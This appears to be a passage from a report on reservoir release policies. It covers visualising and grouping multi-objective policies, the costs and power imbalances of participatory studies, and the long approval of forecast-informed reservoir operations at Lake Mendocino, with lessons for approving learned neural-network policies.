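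The network also estimated that without pumping in the summer of 2025, the reservoir would have been about 3°C warmer near the surface and 4°C warmer over the top five metres. Measurements cannot confirm this estimate because it describes conditions that did not occur. The network could also have the same fault as the drainage models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which forecast well without having learned what a pump does. The committee could check the estimate against its slower physical simulation.

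Members propose a pumping rate, the tool shows them the likely temperatures, and they decide. Because the tool does not recommend a rate, the decision and the reasons for it stay with people, which may make an opaque model easier to accept. However, the tool does not search for a better policy, so the committee sees only the options it thinks of. Steele describes how members can use the tool in meetings but gives no example of a decision that it changed.

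### Showing and grouping the options

Participants cannot discuss 1,490 policies one by one. Giuliani and colleagues drew each policy as a cone in a three-dimensional chart. The cone's position showed three objectives, its direction Chester's supply, its size Baltimore's supply and its colour revenue. They also used a parallel coordinates plot, in which each objective has a vertical axis and each policy is a line crossing all the axes. Where lines cross between two axes, a gain on one objective goes with a loss on the other.

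Smith and colleagues used interactive parallel plots in their workshop so that managers could select and compare plans. This is close to what the British water companies had said they valued most in software. To save time, however, the researchers showed only 20 hand-picked plans out of about 1,000.

For *RL4Water*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Tezcan (2024) asked 16 computer science students to rate different displays of simulated trade-offs between Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia on the Nile. Stacked bar charts and parallel coordinates did best, and the spider plot, which puts the objectives on spokes around a centre, did worst. The students had no preference between seeing every policy and seeing policies in groups. *Investigation of Different Visualization Techniques for the Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Results*, Tezcan's poster on the same work, adds that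 bars were clearest while parallel coordinates were most useful. The students are probably more used to charts than many water users are, and they had no country's interests to defend, so their ratings are at most a guide to which displays to try with real negotiators.

Grouping can mislead if it considers only the scores. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, note that two water policies can have similar average results but very different risks of disaster. Their method of policy summarisation therefore groups policies by how they behave as well as by how they score. To describe a policy's behaviour, they run it 50 times and keep the five situations in which the choice of action mattered most:

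importance = highest Q − lowest Q

Q is the value of an action in a given situation, as in value-based learning. When the invented reservoir holds 90 units and a storm is coming, the best release might have a value of 80 and the worst 20, so the importance is the difference, 60. In a mild week, the values might be 70 and 68, and the importance would be only 2.

An evolutionary search then looks for groupings in which policies resemble the others in their own group and differ from those outside it. The researchers score each policy as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 8, the policy scores 0.75, and the best possible score is 1. The search calculates separate scores for results and behaviour, then produces several groupings that balance the two. A manager could look at one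 typical policy from each group.

Osika and colleagues tested the method on four standard problems, where it clearly beat ordinary clustering on one, did somewhat better on two and was about equal on the fourth. They examined a simulated motorway in detail. Grouping its 12 driving policies by results gave very different groups from grouping them by behaviour. For example, three fast policies had similar scores, but one kept a much larger distance from the car in front.

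The method would need some changes for a reservoir. It compares the important situations but not the actions taken in them, so a full lake before a storm could count as important for two policies even though one opens the gates and the other keeps them shut. Engineers could add the release to the description of each situation. They would also have to estimate Q for policies from direct policy search, which does not calculate it, and make sure the 50 runs include rare floods.

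### Cost, power and untested floods

Participation takes a lot of time. Sixteen months passed between the two Colorado workshops, and the researchers spent about three months preparing the second, including trial runs with other water professionals. If participants ask for a new objective, engineers may have to repeat the search. The search for Conowingo took about 200,000 hours of computing, although Giuliani and colleagues found that a tenth to a fifth of it would have given nearly the same policies. A large utility could do this for an important dam, but a small irrigation district probably could not.

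Powerful users can also dominate without talking the most. A study that starts from current operation, as at Conowingo, starts from the priorities of whoever runs the dam now. Recreation had no priority in that baseline and gained little from the recommended policy. In Colorado, the managers made their choices alone before discussing them, which makes it harder for one person to lead the rest. But the farmers whose water Eldorado might buy were represented only by an objective that discouraged taking more water than necessary. A manager who defends a policy by pointing to an agreement should be able to say who set each threshold and who was absent.

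Agreement on goals also does not show that a policy is safe in a flood that nobody has tested. None of the six objectives at Conowingo concerned flooding, so even unanimous support for the recommended policy would not have shown how it handles a flood. Adding a flood objective helps only to the extent that the simulated floods are realistic. Residents can tell the engineers about a creek that the simulator leaves out, but somebody still has to measure how fast it rises and run the policy again.

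## How forecast-based releases won official approval in the United States

A dam under Corps rules can use a new policy routinely only once it is in the dam's water control manual. Forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO), a programme that lets weather and inflow forecasts guide releases, entered the manual for Lake Mendocino in northern California in October 2025. FIRO is not a black box, so its history gives some idea of how long approval takes when opacity is not the obstacle.

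### Water on the ground

According to *Phase III of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations in the USACE* (2023), the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers for decades operated its dams based only on water already on the ground. If a January storm raised a hypothetical reservoir with a 60-unit ceiling to 70 units, staff had to release the extra ten to make room for the next storm, even if forecasters expected two dry weeks.

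This made sense when the Corps wrote most of its manuals for western dams, because forecasts were not yet reliable enough to use in flood control (Western States Water Council, 2025). A lake level is also easier to defend than a forecast, since anyone can read the gauge.

In May 2016 the Corps added a sentence to its water control regulation allowing staff to use forecasts to plan future operations. Releases should still follow the plan based on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) points out that the change permits the use of forecasts without defining how to use them. Talbot leads the Corps's work on FIRO, the programme meant to work out that definition. Two months after the change, the U.S. Army's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* (2016) described the work in California as a five-year research assessment.

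### Counting forecasts against a risk curve

Lake Mendocino, which inspired the reservoir in Gautam and colleagues' study of biased operators, lies behind a Corps dam on a branch of the Russian River. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The rule curve allows 68,400 acre-feet of storage in mid-winter and 111,000 in summer, and water starts to run over the emergency spillway at 116,500. The Corps decides releases when the lake is above the curve, and the local agency, Sonoma Water, decides them the rest of the time.

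Since 2006 less water has reached the lake from the neighbouring Eel River, so Sonoma Water had a strong reason to keep more of the winter rain. Most floods there come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can follow across the Pacific for days.

Chris Delaney, an engineer at Sonoma Water, developed the first version of the forecasting method in 2015 as a personal research project, according to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi‐Purpose Reservoir* (2020). It is called ensemble forecast operations, and Taylor and colleagues later tested a version at Lake Oroville. The ensemble consists of 61 forecasts of inflow over the next 15 days. Each day, a program takes these steps:

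1. It adds each forecast to today's storage, assuming that no water leaves the lake.
2. For each of the 15 days, it counts the share of forecasts that would take the lake above 111,000 acre-feet.
3. It compares these shares with a risk curve, which sets the largest acceptable share for each day.
4. If a share is too large, it finds the release that would bring it back down to the curve, within the limits of the outlet and the river.

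Suppose the invented reservoir holds 70 units and its storage limit is 90. Ten forecasts for the next five days predict inflows of 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 35 and 60 units. Without a release, the lake would end up at 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90, 94, 105 or 130. Three of the ten results, or 30 percent, exceed the limit, but the risk curve allows only 10 percent on day five. The operator therefore has to release 15 units, which lowers the second-highest result from 105 to 90 and leaves only one result above the limit.

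Here the forecasts lead to a larger release than the ten units the old principle would have required. But if no forecast had been above 20 units, the lake would not have passed 90 in any of them, and the staff could have kept all ten units for the summer.

### How the risk curve was fitted

The risk curve consists of 15 numbers, which a computer chose by trial in simulation. In the broad sense, then, it is a small learned policy. Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, in the paper that CW3E summarises, calculate that there are far too many possible curves to test them all. (With 61 values for each of 15 days there are 61¹⁵, or about 6 × 10²⁶. The published figure, 15⁶¹, has the two numbers the wrong way round.)

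To get a manageable number, they simulated the lake as if its operators had perfect forecasts. For each day of that simulation, they worked out the risks that the real forecasting system would have shown, and used the result as a candidate curve. The first set of training years produced 1,124 different candidates. They ran the lake under each one and scored it:

score = (S + Q) × N

S and Q each run from 0 to 1. S is higher when the lake is fuller on 10 May, at the end of the flood season, and Q is higher when there is less flooding at Hopland, a town downstream. N is 1 if the lake never spills and 0 if it does. The researchers included N because reservoir operators had told them they strongly wanted to avoid using the spillway.

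They repeated the search five times, each time training on 16 years and testing on the other ten. Three of the searches produced the same curve, which beat at least 92 percent of the candidates in the test years. The training years for the fifth search did not include the flood of February 1986. Its best curve scored 1.69 in training but zero in the test years, when it let the lake spill. If leaving out one flood can spoil a policy with 15 numbers, engineers should be at least as worried about a network with thousands. The researchers then fitted the final curve to all 26 years, leaving none for testing. They described it as a proof of concept and expected a more thorough search before full use.

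A share of 10 percent on the curve does not mean a 10 percent chance of exceeding the limit. Delaney and colleagues found that the forecasts for December to March tended to be too low, particularly for the first six days. The search fitted the curve to those forecasts, including their errors, so a better forecasting system might need a new curve.

This calculation is too long to do by hand every morning, since 61 forecasts over 15 days give 915 storage figures. But an operator can see which forecasts call for a release and on which day, then ask a forecaster about the storm they predict. An operator can't look up anything similar in the bumps of a direct-search policy.

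### Which version the committee chose

A steering committee had been working on FIRO at the lake since 2014. It included the Corps, Sonoma Water, federal and state agencies, and CW3E. The committee compared four versions of FIRO with the existing rules on 16 measures, using forecasts for 1985 to 2017 and eight artificial floods of a size expected once in 200 or 500 years. The table gives two of the results, both relative to the existing rules.

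| Version | How it uses forecasts | Typical storage on 10 May | Spill expected once in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Risk curve, with no separate winter limit | +27% | −61% |
| Hybrid | Same method, but storage in mid-winter may not exceed 80,050 acre-feet | +15% | −79% |
| Modified hybrid | As the hybrid, but the lake can start refilling on 15 February | +20% | −80% |
| Five-day forecast | A single inflow forecast selects one of three guide curves | +18% | −61% |

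The full version stored the most water, but the committee ruled it out as "beyond the limits of reservoir operator confidence". It recommended the modified hybrid, which counts forecasts in the same way and would have been just as easy or hard for operators to follow. The hybrid added a limit on how much extra water a mistaken forecast could leave in the lake. The full version had other drawbacks, including 13 percent less hydropower. Still, the limit cost little, since Jasperse and colleagues estimate annual benefits of $9.4 million for the modified hybrid and $9.9 million for the full version.

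The committee also passed over the simplest option, the five-day version developed by the Corps' own engineers, although it stored nearly as much water as the modified hybrid. The committee preferred the hybrid partly because it explicitly accounts for forecast uncertainty. The choice was not entirely disinterested, because Sonoma Water, where the ensemble method began, co-chaired the committee. Even so, Corps officials on the committee were willing to recommend a calculation that no operator could do by hand, as long as its effects had a limit.

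### A year's wait for a temporary trial

By the time of this choice, operators had used the hybrid for two winters under temporary deviations from the manual. The committee wanted to change storage by up to 10 percent of the total, but a minor deviation in this part of the country allows at most 5 percent. It therefore needed a major deviation, which requires an assessment of risk and uncertainty and some environmental review. The committee applied on 1 November 2017, hoping to start that winter, and the Corps' regional commander approved the request on 1 November 2018.

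The deviation let the Corps keep up to 11,650 extra acre-feet. The winter of 2018–19 was wet, and by April the lake held no more than it would have under the old rules. In February an atmospheric river stalled over the basin. The forecasts had missed this, so the operators had less warning than usual, but they still managed the lake safely. The next winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the lake ended it with 19 percent more water than it would have under the old rules, or over 11,000 acre-feet. About 5,000 acre-feet of that arrived from the Eel River during a rainless February, and the old rules would have had the Corps release it to flow to the sea.

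These trials could not show how the method would handle a flood larger than any in those two winters. They were useful partly because they taught the team about the operators. The dam's designers had expected it to spill about once in 50 years, but the operators would have regarded any spill as a failure. The team also found that a high lake in spring blocked access to a campground, which mattered to the local economy. Some team members had not known this. For the second winter, the committee considered letting the lake refill earlier but decided against it, because the Corps district was reluctant after the missed forecast and a further environmental review might have delayed approval.

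The method was advisory throughout. On their screen, operators could start from the manual's release, the hybrid's recommended release, or one of their own, then edit it and simulate its effect on the lake and the towns downstream. Only the Corps' San Francisco district could select the release and send it to the river forecasters. Meanwhile, CW3E's website ran several versions of the method every day without controlling any water, so the team could compare what each would have done.

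### Discretion within a fixed zone

The committee published its assessment in February 2021, according to *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino* (Fimbres Wood, 2021). It estimated that the Corps might finish the new manual in the 2022 water year, which ended in September 2022. The Corps approved the manual, the first to include FIRO, on 8 October 2025, three years later than estimated and 11 years after the committee began. *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, 2025) reports that the dam's flood control schedules had not changed in 66 years.

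The new manual keeps the existing legal boundary between the flood pool and the water supply pool. Above that boundary, it adds a zone of 11,650 acre-feet, the same size as in the trials, in which the Corps' water manager may decide whether to keep or release water. According to the Western States Water Council, these decisions are based on five-day forecasts from the National Weather Service. Talbot and Yeates write that it takes two days to release the extra water and another one to three for it to flow past Guerneville, a town that often floods. The manager therefore needs to know about a storm three to five days ahead.

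Forecasts of dry weather are especially useful for keeping water. *Development of Forecast Information Requirements*, a study for the programme, found them very reliable up to five days ahead. The worst miss would have added roughly 5,000 acre-feet of unexpected water to the lake. Even in mid-winter with the zone full, that would leave some 31,000 acre-feet of space below the spillway. A manager can give that figure to a worried resident without explaining ensembles.

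Discretion also leaves the manager with more to explain. The staff at Addicks and Barker could point to a printed schedule. A manager at Lake Mendocino who keeps water before a flood can say that the manual allowed it, but must still justify the choice, and can use the forecasts to do so. Talbot and Yeates add that state and local water agencies now defend the Corps' decisions in public, which would help considerably, though this is the programme's own account.

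### Costs, benefits and the next dams

Talbot and Yeates put total spending on FIRO research up to fiscal year 2026 at $93.4 million and the value of the extra water at $124.8 million. Lake Mendocino and Lake Sonoma, which are in the same river basin, account for $118 million of that value over five years, and Prado Dam in southern California accounts for the rest. Their estimate that the water is enough for 249,500 homes adds the years together, so a home supplied for five years counts five times.

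They do not explain in their presentation how they valued the water, at roughly $500 per home per year. The two totals are also hard to compare, because the spending includes research for dams that have not yet stored extra water, and the benefits leave out flood protection. A CW3E study that Environmental News Network's *Study* reported in September 2026 estimates that FIRO could save California $100 million to $200 million a year. CW3E helps lead the programme, so an independent estimate would be more persuasive.

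The programme lists 20 dams as sites: 13 in Oregon, six in California and one in Washington. By July 2026 only Lake Mendocino had a completed manual. More should follow, because the U.S. Congress included FIRO in a water law in 2024. The Corps must now incorporate FIRO "to the maximum extent practicable", but only when it updates a manual, and many manuals have gone decades without an update. The requirement covers the Corps's own dams and other owners' dams where it regulates flood operations. What is practicable also depends on the quality of rainfall forecasts, which are best in the West and poorer in the central and south-eastern states. The law also requires a FIRO assessment of each reservoir in six western states, according to *WRDA Funding Bill Passes Congress*, from ACWA, an association of Californian water agencies.

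Talbot and Yeates expect assessments of future sites to take about two years if expedited and about four if done in full. An update can go ahead without an assessment, but they say the benefits will be greater with one. In July 2026 they said the Corps would publish a bulletin later that year on the lessons so far and the routes to approval. The list of Corps bulletins on the Whole Building Design Guide, a construction standards website, had none on FIRO up to 18 June 2026.

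### What a learned policy could borrow

FIRO took more than a decade to get into one manual, although its users could trace each recommendation to particular forecasts. Opacity therefore cannot be the only barrier to new release methods. A survey of official manuals in 2024 would have found no FIRO either, and opacity would not have explained its absence.

Part of that decade, however, went into improving forecasts of atmospheric rivers rather than winning approval, and a policy using only storage and date would not need those forecasts. FIRO was also the first of its kind and started before the Corps had changed its regulation. But it had a local agency short of water, a large research budget and support in Congress, and few learned policies have any of these. One case cannot show how much longer an opaque method would have taken.

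A learned policy could go through much of the same approval process. Forbis (2020), in *Water Control Manual Update Process*, lists the steps of a manual update, which include workshops with stakeholders, a study of flood frequencies, and models of existing operations and the alternatives. Engineers could include a learned policy among those alternatives. According to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *FIRO Screening Guide* (2025), the Corps judges FIRO at a site by comparing it with existing operations. The Corps could evaluate a neural network in the same way as a guide curve. If the network did well, engineers could run it daily alongside actual operations without following its recommendations, then apply for a temporary deviation.

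The fixed zone may be the most useful idea to borrow. The staff of the invented reservoir could accept the trained policy's advice only when it would leave between 50 and 70 units in the lake. With 55 units in the lake and 20 expected, they could accept the recommended release of 24, which would leave 51, but would refuse a release of 30, which would leave 45. They could work out how much harm the policy could do at either edge of the zone without understanding how it chose a release. However, the policy could still make poor choices inside the zone every week.

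Reviewers would probably require more testing of a learned policy than they did of FIRO. The committee tested its versions of FIRO on eight artificial floods. With a risk curve, it is fairly easy to predict the response to a slightly larger flood, because more forecasts would exceed the limit and the release would increase. A neural network might perform well in all eight floods and badly in one that falls between them, so engineers would need to test it on thousands of floods.

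Updates to a learned policy would also be harder to approve. Jasperse and colleagues wanted to let the zone grow as forecasts improved, with the manual describing how to review it. If its upper limit rises from 80,050 acre-feet, reviewers can see what changes. But when engineers retrain a network on five more years of data, any of its releases may change, and the Corps would have to decide whether the retrained network was still the policy it had approved.
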